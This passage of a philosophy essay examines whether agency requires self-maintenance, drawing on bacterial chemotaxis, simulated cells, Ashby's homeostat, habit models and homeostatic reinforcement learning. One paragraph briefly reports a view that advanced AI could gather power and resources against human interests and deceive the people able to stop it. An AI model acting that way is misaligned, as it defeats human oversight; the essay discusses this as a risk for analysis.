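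The objection also assumes that a trained system's goal is whatever its reward function measures. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the idea that all goals can be thought of as maximising reward a dogma. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* adds that a system trained on a reward function may not adopt it as its goal. Suppose a robot is trained to reach a chest that is always under a blue lamp. It may learn to go to the lamp instead, and if somebody later moves the lamp to an empty corridor, the robot will go there. Nobody gave it that goal, but this hardly makes the goal its own, since a faulty machine can also behave in ways nobody intended.

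### What depends on the threshold

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a much higher minimum than Dung, for whom minimal goal-directedness is enough. It requires a standing intention, perception of the situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection among options under constraints, and revision in response to feedback. On its account, a system that lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is. The two thresholds would be useful for different purposes, so neither is simply mistaken, and the choice between them depends on what we want to decide by calling something an agent.

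We might want to decide whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. On the view that Dung calls dominant, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Several philosophers have recently suggested that some form of agency would be enough, even without consciousness. Dung doesn't endorse this suggestion, but he considers which form of agency it would require.

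Minimal goal-directedness is necessary but not sufficient for agency to matter morally. A system that prefers nothing has no interests of the kind agency could provide. But a bacterium prefers sugar to poison, and we do not wrong it by killing it when we wash our hands. Planning adds interests in the future, and death may be bad for us partly because it frustrates our long-term goals. But an interest that does not otherwise matter morally does not come to matter just because it concerns the future. Dung finds reflection more promising. A being that considers what it wants and endorses it has come to care about its own interests, and perhaps they begin to matter for that reason.

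If this is right, we could agree that language model agents have minimal agency and still have no reason to think we owe them anything. Self-maintenance alone would not change this, since the bacterium maintains itself too.

Dung also considers whether advanced AI might gather power and resources against human interests. He thinks autonomy, direct impact and planning matter most to this risk. If a system needs a person to prompt it or carry out its outputs, people can stop helping when they see that something is wrong, although the system might deceive them, or they might be using it to do harm themselves. Whether the system's goals are its own makes little difference to this danger, because a system accumulating money and computers for a goal somebody else gave it could be just as hard to stop. So even if the self-maintenance account is correct and no current AI system is an agent, that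 is not a reason to think these systems are safe.

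## Evidence from bacteria and simulated cells

The self-maintenance account depends on bacteria more than its rivals do. Butlin can deny that a bacterium is an agent without giving up anything important, but a swimming bacterium is the only agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' table of cases. Biologists have studied this kind of swimming for more than half a century, mostly in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of their findings support the account, but others raise problems for it.

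### How *E. coli* finds sugar

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating several long, thin flagella. When the motors at their base turn counter-clockwise, the cell moves in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When motors turn clockwise, the cell tumbles and then points in a roughly random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

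The cell cannot steer towards sugar. Instead, it tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so runs that happen to go the right way last longer than the others. Biologists call movement of this kind, towards or away from a chemical, chemotaxis. In *E. coli* it works like this:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind sugar molecules. Inside the cell, these receptors control an enzyme called CheA.
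2. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which moves to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. So an active CheA means more tumbling.
3. When more sugar binds, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.
4. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. This makes CheA more active again and brings tumbling back to its usual rate. If the sugar decreases, enzymes remove methyl groups.

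The methyl groups serve as a memory. The amount of bound sugar depends on the concentration now, while the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration a few seconds ago, because the enzymes act slowly. CheA responds to both, and therefore to the difference between them. A cell that stays where the sugar is plentiful but constant soon tumbles as often as it did before it got there. In 1986 Segall, Block and Berg exposed cells to brief pulses of attractant and found that a cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it.

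The cell senses only a chemical intensity that rises or falls. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own movement through space, so although we see a sugar gradient under the microscope, the cell could not detect it as a gradient.

### Swimming towards what it cannot eat

These four steps do not depend on whether the sugar feeds the cell. Julius Adler concluded in 1969 that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for bacteria to swim towards it. Mutants that could not metabolise galactose still swam towards it, and cells were also attracted to some chemicals they could not metabolise. Some chemicals that they metabolised extensively did not attract them. Attractants with similar structures competed with one another, as expected if they shared a receptor, but attractants with unrelated structures did not.

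D-fucose is one example. *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium*, a study of a related bacterium, describes it as a non-metabolisable analogue of galactose. Yet *Chemotaxis Toward Sugars in Escherichia coli* (Adler, Hazelbauer and Dahl, 1973) lists it among the most effective attractants tested, with a threshold near or below 10⁻⁵ moles per litre (less than two milligrams per litre of water).

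The cell uses the same machinery to swim towards galactose, which does feed it, so the difficulty for the self-maintenance account remains even if its defenders treat fucose as an experimenters' trick. If Adler was right, a starving cell and a well-fed one will respond to galactose in the same way, because the cell's condition does not affect the pathway from receptor to motor. The pathway therefore looks very much like the fixed-rule controller that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an outside constraint. This may be why the bacterium they list in their table is one performing "metabolic-dependent chemotaxis", in which the cell's metabolism continually influences where it swims.

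*E. coli*'s metabolism builds its receptors and motors, but that does not seem enough to make the bacterium's movement an action. A person's metabolism also builds and fuels the muscles that shake in a Parkinson's tremor, and the tremor is not supposed to be an action.

A better reply is that clause 2.2 of the definition requires only that a change in the interaction help to maintain the system, and swimming towards galactose does help. But in their shorter version of the definition, Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent regulates its interactions "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions". This could mean that the behaviour fits the norms or that the norms guide it. If a van cannot go faster than 30 miles an hour, its driver keeps to a 30-mile-an-hour limit whether or not he has noticed the signs. Adler's results suggest that *E. coli*'s behaviour fits its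 norms in much the same way. Natural selection has given it receptors for chemicals that usually come with food, and those receptors determine how it swims.

### Bacteria that respond to their own metabolism

Adler's conclusion does not hold for all bacteria, or even for everything that *E. coli* does. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews the evidence. The best case is the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. It does not swim towards chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot metabolise. If experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that one but still swims towards the others. When it already has enough of another food, none of the tested attractants draws it. The better a chemical supports its growth, the more strongly that chemical attracts it.

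*E. coli* also seems to respond to its metabolism in some cases. Adler had cited glycerol as a chemical that the cells metabolise without seeking, but Zhulin and his collaborators later saw them swim towards it at similar concentrations. The cells' movement towards oxygen depends on their ability to use it. Biologists call such behaviour energy taxis because the cell responds to how well it is producing energy. It generally does so through changes in its electron transport system, a chain of reactions that releases energy from food.

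Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, describes a simple test for distinguishing the two kinds of behaviour by changing what the organism needs and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. *A. brasilense* passes this test, and *E. coli* swimming towards galactose fails it. So at least one real bacterium makes its own boundary, changes its own course, and does so in response to how its metabolism is going. This is good evidence that a very simple organism can meet all three of the 2009 conditions together.

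This doesn't show that the conditions separate bacteria from machines. In *E. coli*, energy taxis generally works through the same CheA enzyme, but the receptors respond to the cell's energy production instead of an external chemical. Such a receptor works like a fuel gauge, which a robot vacuum cleaner also has. If the bacterium is an agent and the vacuum cleaner is not, the reason must still be clause 1, not how either responds to its own state.

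There may also be a more direct link between metabolism and swimming. *E. coli* cells that lack most of the usual signalling machinery can still perform limited chemotaxis. Fumarate, a product of the cell's metabolism, acts directly on the motor and makes clockwise turning more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggested that the cell might find food this way without any receptor, but as of 2010 nobody had tested this idea.

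### A simulated cell without receptors

Egbert and colleagues simulated the simplest cell they could devise to find out how much such a direct link could achieve. Inside the cell, a raw material and an energy source react to produce a catalyst and waste. The catalyst speeds up the reaction that makes it, but it also decays, so it disappears without more raw material and energy. The chance that the cell will tumble at any moment is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A starved cell therefore keeps running, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays where it is.

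This is cruder than *E. coli*'s method, since the cell wanders at random until it reaches a good place and then more or less stops. Yet when Egbert and colleagues spread 100 such cells evenly over a square with one patch of food in it, most of them ended up near the food. The cells also responded sensibly to several changes:

- When there was enough of another food everywhere, they no longer gathered at the patch.
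- When there were two patches and a chemical made the food in one of them unusable, they left that patch and stayed at the other.
- When a poison that disrupted their metabolism was added to one area, they moved out of it, although they had no way of detecting the poison itself.
- When a food was useless to them without a second chemical, they ignored it until they had wandered into a strip where they could absorb that chemical. After that, the food attracted them.

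Biologists had observed behavior much like the first three results in *A. brasilense* and other bacteria. The last result was loosely based on a finding that bacteria respond more strongly to a sugar if they have grown on it. In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, the same researchers simulated a cell that encounters a compound that opens a new metabolic pathway. The cell then starts swimming towards that compound.

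These results answer the complaint that the self-maintenance account explains nothing about behaviour that goal-directedness does not already explain. A cell that responds to its own metabolism can avoid a poison that neither it nor its ancestors have ever met, whereas a cell that relies on receptors for particular chemicals needs a suitable receptor for each poison. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. The simulated cell would need nothing extra to deal with them, but a cell with receptors would need a good deal of special machinery. However, the simulated cell responds only to immediate effects, so it would be attracted to a slow poison that sped up its metabolism at first.

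But the model gives less support to self-maintenance than it seems to. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that the catalyst did not strictly need to produce itself. A simpler reaction that turned food into a product that controlled the tumbling would have given much of the same behaviour. The behaviour depends mostly on the connection between the cell's chemistry and its movement, and one could build that connection into a system that does not maintain itself.

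The simulated cell doesn't clearly meet the individuality condition either. The membrane around its reactions is an assumption of the model, whereas a real cell has to make its own. Swimming also uses none of the simulated cell's energy. Because running is its default state, it would keep swimming even if its metabolism stopped. Egbert and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and say that later versions will need to include the energy that movement requires.

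### Which kind of cell survives

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a single model to compare how well a cell survives when it responds to its own metabolism and when it responds only to its surroundings. The simulated cell turns food into metabolic product. It dies if the product runs out and bursts if too much builds up, though he notes that death by overfeeding may be rare in modern bacteria. He gave the cell four rules for seeking or avoiding food, tuned each to work as well as possible, and started the cell in many conditions.

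The rules differ most clearly in what happens to a cell that begins with very little metabolic product.

| What the cell responds to | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The amount of food around it | It moves to the level of food that usually suits it, which is too little for it to recover, and dies |
| The amount of metabolic product inside it | It seeks more and more food until the product has recovered, by which time there is so much food that it bursts |
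| Whether the product is rising or falling | It survives, but in a state where a small disturbance could kill it |
| Rising or falling product when there is little of it, and food when there is plenty | It survives in a much safer state |

Over all the starting conditions, the cell that responded only to food survived more often than the cell that responded only to the amount of its own product. The cell that responded to the rise and fall of its product did better than both, and the cell that switched between rules did best. Egbert explains that a cell's growth rate depends on both its food and its metabolism, so a rule that ignores either will sometimes be fatal, whereas the product's rate of change reflects both. He adds that the two simplest rules might rank differently with other settings, and that the model leaves out one advantage of receptors, which can detect traces of food too faint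 to affect the metabolism.

With these settings, the cell with the fixed rule about food survived better than the cell with the simplest rule about its own state. This is a problem for anyone who claims that only the cell guided by its own viability is an agent. If agency consists in acting in ways that sustain oneself, as clause 2.2 suggests, its method can hardly disqualify the more successful cell. If method matters more than success, defenders of the self-maintenance account need to explain why.

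### Droplets, wires and grass fires

Chemists have tried to produce similar behaviour in the laboratory. In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and colleagues put an oil droplet containing a chemical fuel into alkaline water. The fuel reacted where the oil met the water, forming soap-like molecules that changed the surface tension. This made the surface flow, which pushed the droplet along. The reaction went faster on the more alkaline side, so the droplet moved that way, towards water where the reaction would go faster still.

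The droplet apparently passes the test of changing needs. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, say that if acid sped up the reaction instead, the droplet would move towards acid. But it is doubtful whether anything here maintains itself. An oil droplet in water is stable without doing anything. Egbert (2021), who presents a computer model of such droplets, concedes this, but suggests that the combination of the reaction, the flow and the movement is what preserves itself.

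His own results make that hard to accept for the droplets in the laboratory. In his simulations of them, droplets that were free to move used up their fuel sooner than those he held still, but made the same total amount of product. Simulated droplets that could pick up more fuel from the water did better when they moved. They went back and forth between a fuel-rich area and an alkali-rich area before settling between the two, nearer the fuel if they absorbed it more slowly. But the reaction also continued, though more slowly, in droplets that could refuel but not move, whereas Clause 1.1 requires processes that would run down without one another.

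Later laboratory work has come closer to self-maintenance in some respects. Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, notes that experimenters had usually supplied the fuel at the start and then let it run down, and describes a robotic workstation that can keep droplets active for longer, though there the robot does the maintaining. *Adaptive artificial evolution of droplet protocells in a 3D-printed fluidic chemorobotic platform* (2017) reports experiments on evolving simple oil droplets in different environments, building on earlier work in which artificial selection had changed how such droplets behave. A 2022 review, *Evolution of Proliferative Model Protocells Highly Responsive to the Environment*, describes droplets that repeatedly divide. They contain a molecule that helps to make more of itself and stabilises the boundary between oil and water. A much better test than any of these would be a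 droplet that made its own boundary and moved to where it could make more of it.

Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues also discuss systems that are even less like cells. Metal balls partly submerged in oil under a high voltage arrange themselves into branching wires. These wires hold together only under the voltage, and they reorient to span the places where it is strongest. In simulations of a chemical that makes more of itself from a food chemical, round spots form and drift towards more food, because each spot grows faster on the side with more food and dies away on the other. Spots also move away from a toxin that slows their growth.

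A grass fire moves in the same way. It spreads faster where the grass is drier and goes out where nothing is left to burn, so it travels towards fuel, and does so because fuel keeps it burning. If the spots are minimal agents, it is hard to see why the fire is not. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues avoid this question by taking no position on where full agency begins. They are interested in how life started, and the answer may not matter for that.

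It does matter for a definition of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude the fire by appealing to interactional asymmetry. A bacterium can turn its motors in either direction, and this changes the conditions of its interaction with the water. The fire moves only in the sense that it burns faster in some places than in others. I think this is the right reply, but it shows that self-preserving movement is very easy to produce and that their definition relies heavily on interactional asymmetry, a condition they describe as incomplete.

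### What more cells could show

The bacteria and the models are good evidence that agency of the kind Barandiaran and colleagues describe is possible without a brain, and that responding to one's own condition takes surprisingly little chemistry. But they cannot show that a system must have such an organisation to be an agent. Similarly, a biologist who had studied only birds might conclude that flight requires feathers. Studying more birds would not reveal her mistake, because the counterexamples, such as bats, are not birds.

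To test whether agency requires self-maintenance, we would have to look at things that do not maintain themselves. Simulated cells are an odd case, because the computer that runs them makes no membrane and needs no sugar. If a simulated cell really is an agent, then a program can be an agent. If it only represents one, then we learn from it how a cell with that chemistry would behave, but we still don't know whether a machine could cope with new poisons and changing needs in some other way.

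## Evidence from simulated habits and machines with needs

The 2009 definition does not require an agent to be alive, so it allows for an artificial one. Nobody has clearly built one, but since the 1940s people have been building machines with some of the features the definition requires. These machines differ in how much failure harms them. When the earliest one failed, a needle pointed the wrong way, while failure would damage some recent designs.

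### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s from four identical electrical units. Each unit had a magnet on a pivot, with a needle to show its position. Every unit sent a current to the others and to itself, and these currents pushed the magnets from side to side. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives Ashby's equation, which for four units comes to:

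d²xᵢ/dt² = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − j dxᵢ/dt

Here xᵢ is the output of unit i, which we can read as its needle's distance from the centre. The number aᵢ₁ is the strength of the connection from unit 1 to unit i, and it can be negative. The constant h scales the push from the coils, and j is the drag on the needle.

When a single unit is connected only to itself, with h and j both equal to 1, a connection of −1 makes the current always push the needle back towards the centre, so a needle moved aside soon settles there again. A connection of +1 makes the current push the needle away from the centre, so it keeps moving outwards.

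A thermostat has one feedback loop. Ashby's innovation in the homeostat was to add a second loop that could change the first. When a unit's needle strayed outside its limits, a relay moved a switch to its next position, which gave the unit's connections new strengths. Ashby had taken these strengths from a table of random numbers, so a new setting was as likely to make things worse as better. If the needle stayed out of bounds, the switch moved again. With 25 positions on each of four switches, the machine had 390,625 (25⁴) possible settings. It came to rest only when it had found a behaviour that kept the variable within its limits, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* explains.

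This let the homeostat cope with some kinds of interference that Ashby had not planned for individually, whereas a thermostat with crossed wires will go on heating a hot room. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, or tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, the homeostat would try one setting after another until it was stable again.

But Ashby chose the limits, and the homeostat's magnets and switches would have lasted just as long with a needle stuck at the edge. He later imagined a homeostat that could move around "with its critical states set" so that it sought bright light. Battle tested this idea in simulation in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*. The same machine might have sought the dark if its critical states had been set differently.

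### Recovering from inverted vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots. Each robot had a light sensor on either side and a small network of artificial neurons that controlled its movements. A neuron's connections stayed the same while its activity was within a set range and began to change when its activity left that range.

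Di Paolo produced the robots by artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies the controllers that do best. He selected robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within the permitted range. Then he swapped the left and right sensors. At first the robots could no longer find the light. In most cases their neurons also left the permitted range, and their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the light again. They recovered in the same way from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. The model was a simplified version of experiments in which people eventually adapt to goggles that swap left and right.

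Nothing in the robot measures whether it is getting closer to the light, so it is not obvious why this should work. The explanation seems to be that artificial evolution had favoured networks that were steady while the robot approached a light. A network that kept changing until it was steady again therefore had a good chance of ending up as one that approached lights. But a network could also be steady without approaching lights. The swap usually, but not always, pushed the neurons out of range, which suggests that some robots lost the light and nothing inside them triggered a change.

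These results help answer a question the simulated bacteria left open. A machine can cope with a disturbance that neither its designer nor its ancestors prepared it for, even if it does not maintain itself or need anything, as long as it monitors some internal state that usually goes wrong when its behaviour does. Engineers want this ability for practical reasons. Baldini (2026), in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, argues that robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled settings because they cannot deal with the unexpected, and investigates how they could adjust their behaviour while running.

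### Habits that keep themselves going

People walking across a lawn wear a path, which leads more people to walk there. If they stay away for a season, the grass grows back. Habits work similarly. Each morning that a smoker lights a cigarette with her coffee, she becomes more likely to do so the next day, and if she stops for long enough, the habit fades. One habit can also support another. Her coffee prompts her to have a cigarette, which she smokes on the balcony, where she then rings her sister.

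A network of habits could therefore meet the first clause of the 2009 definition, because each habit depends on others, helps produce others, and tends to disappear if isolated. Enactivists call this sensorimotor autonomy. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) suggested it before *Defining Agency* did, defining a kind of autonomy in which a system's behaviour keeps certain variables within viable limits, and placing it at a level separate from metabolism. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo asked whether habits might be "higher forms of autonomous identities" beyond the organism itself.

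If habits can be self-maintaining, they may also be a source of norms. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, use a well-known mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A again. They consider this an error because the baby's habit of reaching for A no longer fits with her other habits and goals. This lets them define failure without mentioning survival or evolution, which is useful because missing the toy puts the baby in no danger.

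In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran built a model of a habit. At any moment, a simulated robot is in what they call a sensorimotor state, which consists of its sensor readings and motor settings. As the robot moves, their program leaves markers in the space of possible states. Each marker records a state that the robot was in and how that state was changing. When the robot comes close to that state again, the marker pushes the motors so that the state changes as it did before. Each marker also has a weight, w, which determines how strongly it pushes:

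dw/dt = −1 + r

The term r is large when the robot's current state is close to the marker and almost zero when it is far from it. Suppose r is 10 when the robot is at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The marker then gains 9 units of weight for each unit of time the robot spends there and loses 1 for each unit it spends elsewhere. The marker therefore keeps its weight only if the robot is there at least a tenth of the time.

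A movement that leads back to where it started strengthens its own markers on each round. Other movements soon fade. Under certain conditions, the robot settled into self-sustaining loops of activity. These loops included the environment as well as the program. For example, a marker might turn the robot towards a lamp, and only the resulting change in light would bring the robot to the next marker.

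A study at the University of Auckland later applied the 2009 definition to patterns of this kind. It argues that some of them are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them last. The case for individuality is fairly good. Each marker in a loop leads to the next, so if enough of them disappeared, the loop would not close and the rest would fade too. These relations determine which markers belong to the loop, regardless of where an observer draws the line. The habit also provides some basis for a norm, since whatever stops the robot from going round is bad for the habit.

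Interactional asymmetry is more doubtful. The study compares the habit's adaptation with bacterial swimming that responds to metabolism and swimming that does not. In the 2014 model, markers that lose weight push the motors less. A failing habit therefore does less and less to cause its own repetition, whereas Egbert's starving cells swam more. If the habit survives a change in its surroundings, that may be because its usual movements still happen to work, much as *E. coli*'s response to galactose works whether or not the cell is hungry.

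Stapleton and Froese (2015) raise a similar problem for flocks of birds in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* In a standard simulation, each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed, and stays near the centre. A flock exists exactly when the birds follow these rules, so no flock can be in trouble and trying to recover. A simulated habit can get worse without ceasing to exist, because its markers can be weak without being gone. But the definition also requires the system to respond to getting worse.

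It is also odd that the agent in the Auckland study would be the habit rather than the robot. A robot with three unconnected habits might contain three agents, and a person's nail-biting might be an agent too. Defenders could avoid this by attributing agency only to a whole network of habits that supports a body's activity in general. That seems sensible, but it makes the models less relevant, because a robot that circles a lamp has nothing like such a network.

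### Agents that are not alive as wholes

Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues on different grounds that autonomous agency does not require biological life. The three conditions of 2009 do not mention life, and she argues that two kinds of system can meet them without being alive as a whole. One is a person together with a device, such as a smartphone, when the two affect each other so closely that it is hard to say which of them is solving a problem. The other is a group that makes its own norms and holds itself together through language. Even a queue is partly like this, because the people in it produce a norm that none of them could impose alone, and the norm then governs how they behave.

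Tomczyk sets aside whether a wholly artificial system could qualify as an agent. She does not rule it out, and expects that such a system would function like an organism without being biologically alive. But her examples do little to make this more likely, because both depend on living people. She says that the person supplies the extended system's intentions. If that person puts the phone down and leaves, what remains has no purposes to pursue. So even if the whole system is not alive, it is not evidence that agency doesn't require life.

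Tomczyk also accepts Fred Cummins's suggestion that an observer can choose which system to consider. For example, if we treat the kitten and the mother who warms it as one system, the source of the movement is inside that system. This makes it much easier to find agents that are not organisms, but the system's boundaries then depend on the observer, which Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to avoid.

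### Machines with needs

A machine with no people in it would need some other source of purposes, and several researchers have tried to supply one by giving machines something like hunger. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer attaches a reward to an outcome. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, the reward depends on the state of the learner. The program has internal variables that stand for such things as energy or temperature, and each has a set point. Its drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

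reward = D before the action − D after the action

Suppose energy is the only variable and its set point is 100. D is the squared distance from the set point, and a meal adds 20 to energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Energy after the meal | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is valuable, worthless or harmful depending on how much energy the program already has. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, a learner that maximises its reward keeps its variables as close as possible to their set points over time. With a discount of γ, the total reward comes to:

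D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The learner cannot change D₀, the drive at the start, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives small. If γ were 1, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the final one, and the learner would gain nothing by eating sooner.

In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man gave several simulated agents needs of this kind and tested when they would help one another. The agents helped only when their partner's state affected their own, so that one agent's shortage became the other's. Observing that the partner was running low was not enough. The theory predicts this, because knowing that another agent is hungry does not change the drive of an agent that is not hungry itself.

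The programmers still chose the set points and, in the last experiment, whose states affected whose. If the energy reaches zero, a typical program ends the episode and starts another with the energy restored.

Man had proposed something more physical in 2019 with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. They noted that engineers usually try to make robots tough, and suggested making some vulnerable instead. Such a robot would have a soft body full of sensors, so it could detect a tear or too much pressure and act to protect itself. They hoped that what the robot sensed would then mean something to it. Their proposal was a research programme, not a finished machine.

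To have needs, the robot would have to respond to danger, and what it protected would have to be what enabled it to respond. Vulnerability alone is not enough, since a wine glass is vulnerable too. A robot that protects its skin because a designer has told it to, but whose motors and computer would work equally well without skin, is similar to the homeostat.

In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried to put a machine's own functioning at risk by modifying an image classifier. When their network classified a handwritten digit, the result could raise or lower the rate at which its neurons learned, so acting on a mistaken classification might reduce its ability to learn. The researchers then kept changing which labels went with which images. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. Unlike AlexNet's labels, this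 network's outputs affected its own later performance, although the network would stay intact even if it stopped learning.

In 2025 Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University described robots that can replace their own parts. The robots are made of bars that lengthen and shorten and join at the ends with magnets. The bars assembled themselves into larger robots, which could pick up more bars and shed broken ones. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar to use like a walking stick and went downhill more than 66 per cent faster. Wyder and colleagues call this process "robot metabolism". The comparison partly fits, because an organism also persists while its material changes. But a cell turns food into enzymes and membrane, whereas these robots pick up finished bars that already contain motors. The bars would also come to no harm if they were left unassembled indefinitely.

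### Froese and Ziemke's requirements

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, set out two principles for building machines with purposes of their own. The system must generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint. They say a machine would have to meet both to have a meaningful perspective on its world, but they do not say that meeting both would make it an agent.

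They accept that researchers can study the second principle on its own by imposing limits from outside, but they think such limits mean nothing to the machine. They discuss an imaginary robot that moves around a table, which another paper had called cognitive because it neither stops nor falls off. If we added a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table, then by the same definition it would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

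| System | Does it regulate itself? | Where do the limits come from? | Does it generate its own identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Yes | Ashby | No |
| Di Paolo's robots | Yes | Di Paolo | No |
| Simulated habits | Doubtful | The habit's need for repetition, under a rule that programmers wrote | Arguably |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Yes | The programmer's set points | No |

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. Current robots don't meet it, because they remain the same machines when switched off. Froese and Ziemke argue that engineers must create conditions in which an agent will form itself, rather than build the agent directly. In their view, this rules out artificial evolution as well as ordinary design, because an evolutionary program needs to start with individuals to select.

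This ban on design goes too far. If chemists built a living cell molecule by molecule, it would maintain itself as well as any other cell, even though they had designed every part. Froese and Ziemke themselves praise the theory of autopoiesis because it lets us judge whether something is alive by what kind of system it is, regardless of where it came from. The same should apply to machines. The problem with most robots is that nothing about them depends on their continuing to act, and this would still be true if they had assembled themselves.

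They also claim a practical advantage for machines that meet the first principle. The homeostat can compensate for a reversed connection but not for a broken relay, because the relay is part of the compensating mechanism. A system that regulated its own organisation would also protect its regulating mechanism. If engineers built such a machine and it survived damage that disabled other robots, that would be evidence that self-maintenance explains some abilities that goal-directedness does not, which is the kind of evidence the self-maintenance account most needs. Wyder's robots are a step towards testing this, because a robot that can replace any of its parts could in principle replace the ones it uses to make repairs.

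### Is a simulated need a real need?

The obvious objection to homeostatic reinforcement learning is that labelling a variable "energy" does not make it a need. We can test whether a need is real by changing only the number that represents it. Setting the program's energy to 100 ends its shortage, because the shortage was only a low number. But if we change a robot vacuum cleaner's battery reading to 100 per cent when the battery is nearly flat, the machine will still soon stop, because it depends on the actual charge.

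This is a good objection to calling a number a need, but it does not show that no program could have needs. Many enactivists think that a system's organisation matters, not its material, and Stapleton and Froese regard it as an open question whether an artificial system could be organised in the right way. If a habit in a brain can be a self-maintaining process, it would be arbitrary to deny that a habit in a computer can be one too just because the computer is made of silicon.

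But the organisation has to be present in the computer, not only in the modeller's description of the computer. A real cell carries out the reactions that sustain it. In Egbert's simulated cell, the amount of catalyst at one moment helps to determine the amount at the next, but the processor calculates both amounts and would run just as well if every amount in the model fell to zero.

Human habits also run on something that would carry on without them, since the smoker's neurons will survive if she stops smoking. If this rules out the simulated cell as a self-maintaining process, it rules out human habits too. Anyone who believes in sensorimotor autonomy therefore has to accept that a pattern can maintain itself without maintaining what it runs on.

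The critic could also point out that a cell decays unless it works to maintain itself, whereas data in a computer stays the same unless a program changes it. The markers' weights in Egbert and Barandiaran's model fall only because the program keeps subtracting from them. The programmers added this precariousness to the habits, and deleting the "−1" from the equation would remove it.

This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Experiments on fruit flies suggest that forgetting is partly active, since flies remember for longer when researchers block certain molecules. So an animal's habits may also be fragile partly because its brain weakens them. Nobody chose this process for the fly, but a feature's origin does not determine whether it is real, as the chemists' cell shows.

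A defender of the self-maintenance account must therefore decide what counts as self-maintaining. If patterns of activity can maintain themselves in the relevant sense, then simulated habits are serious candidates, and objecting that they are only simulations is not enough. If a self-maintaining system must also sustain the material it runs on, then no program or robot in this field qualifies so far, and a robot would qualify only if it made and repaired its own body. The second option is simpler, but it implies that a smoker's habit does not maintain itself, and the 2009 definition relies on such habits to explain how lighting a cigarette could be an action.

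## Attempts to measure agency mathematically

If we could measure self-maintenance, we might settle whether a simulated habit has it. A good measure would apply to both cells and programs, and we could calculate it from how a system changes over time without first deciding whether the system is an agent. Several groups have proposed such measures, but they disagree about what to measure, and each measure leaves some important choices to the person using it.

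### Information that a system needs in order to survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a measure of "semantic" information, which is the information a system needs to stay in existence. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more of an agent it is. For example, a jay that buries acorns in autumn has to remember where they are. If we swapped jays between forests overnight, each would remember as much as before, but many would starve because their memories would no longer match the forest around them.

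Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a period of time.
2. Calculate how closely the system's state matches the state of its surroundings. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.
3. Scramble the match, leave everything else alone, and let the system run.
4. Compare how well the system survives with how well it would have survived without the scrambling.

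They measure survival by entropy, S, which is roughly a measure of how many arrangements a system's parts might be in. The molecules of a living jay must be in one of relatively few arrangements, whereas those of a jay that has rotted into the soil could be in vastly more. The value of the information is the difference at the end of the period:

ΔV = S(with scrambling) − S(without scrambling)

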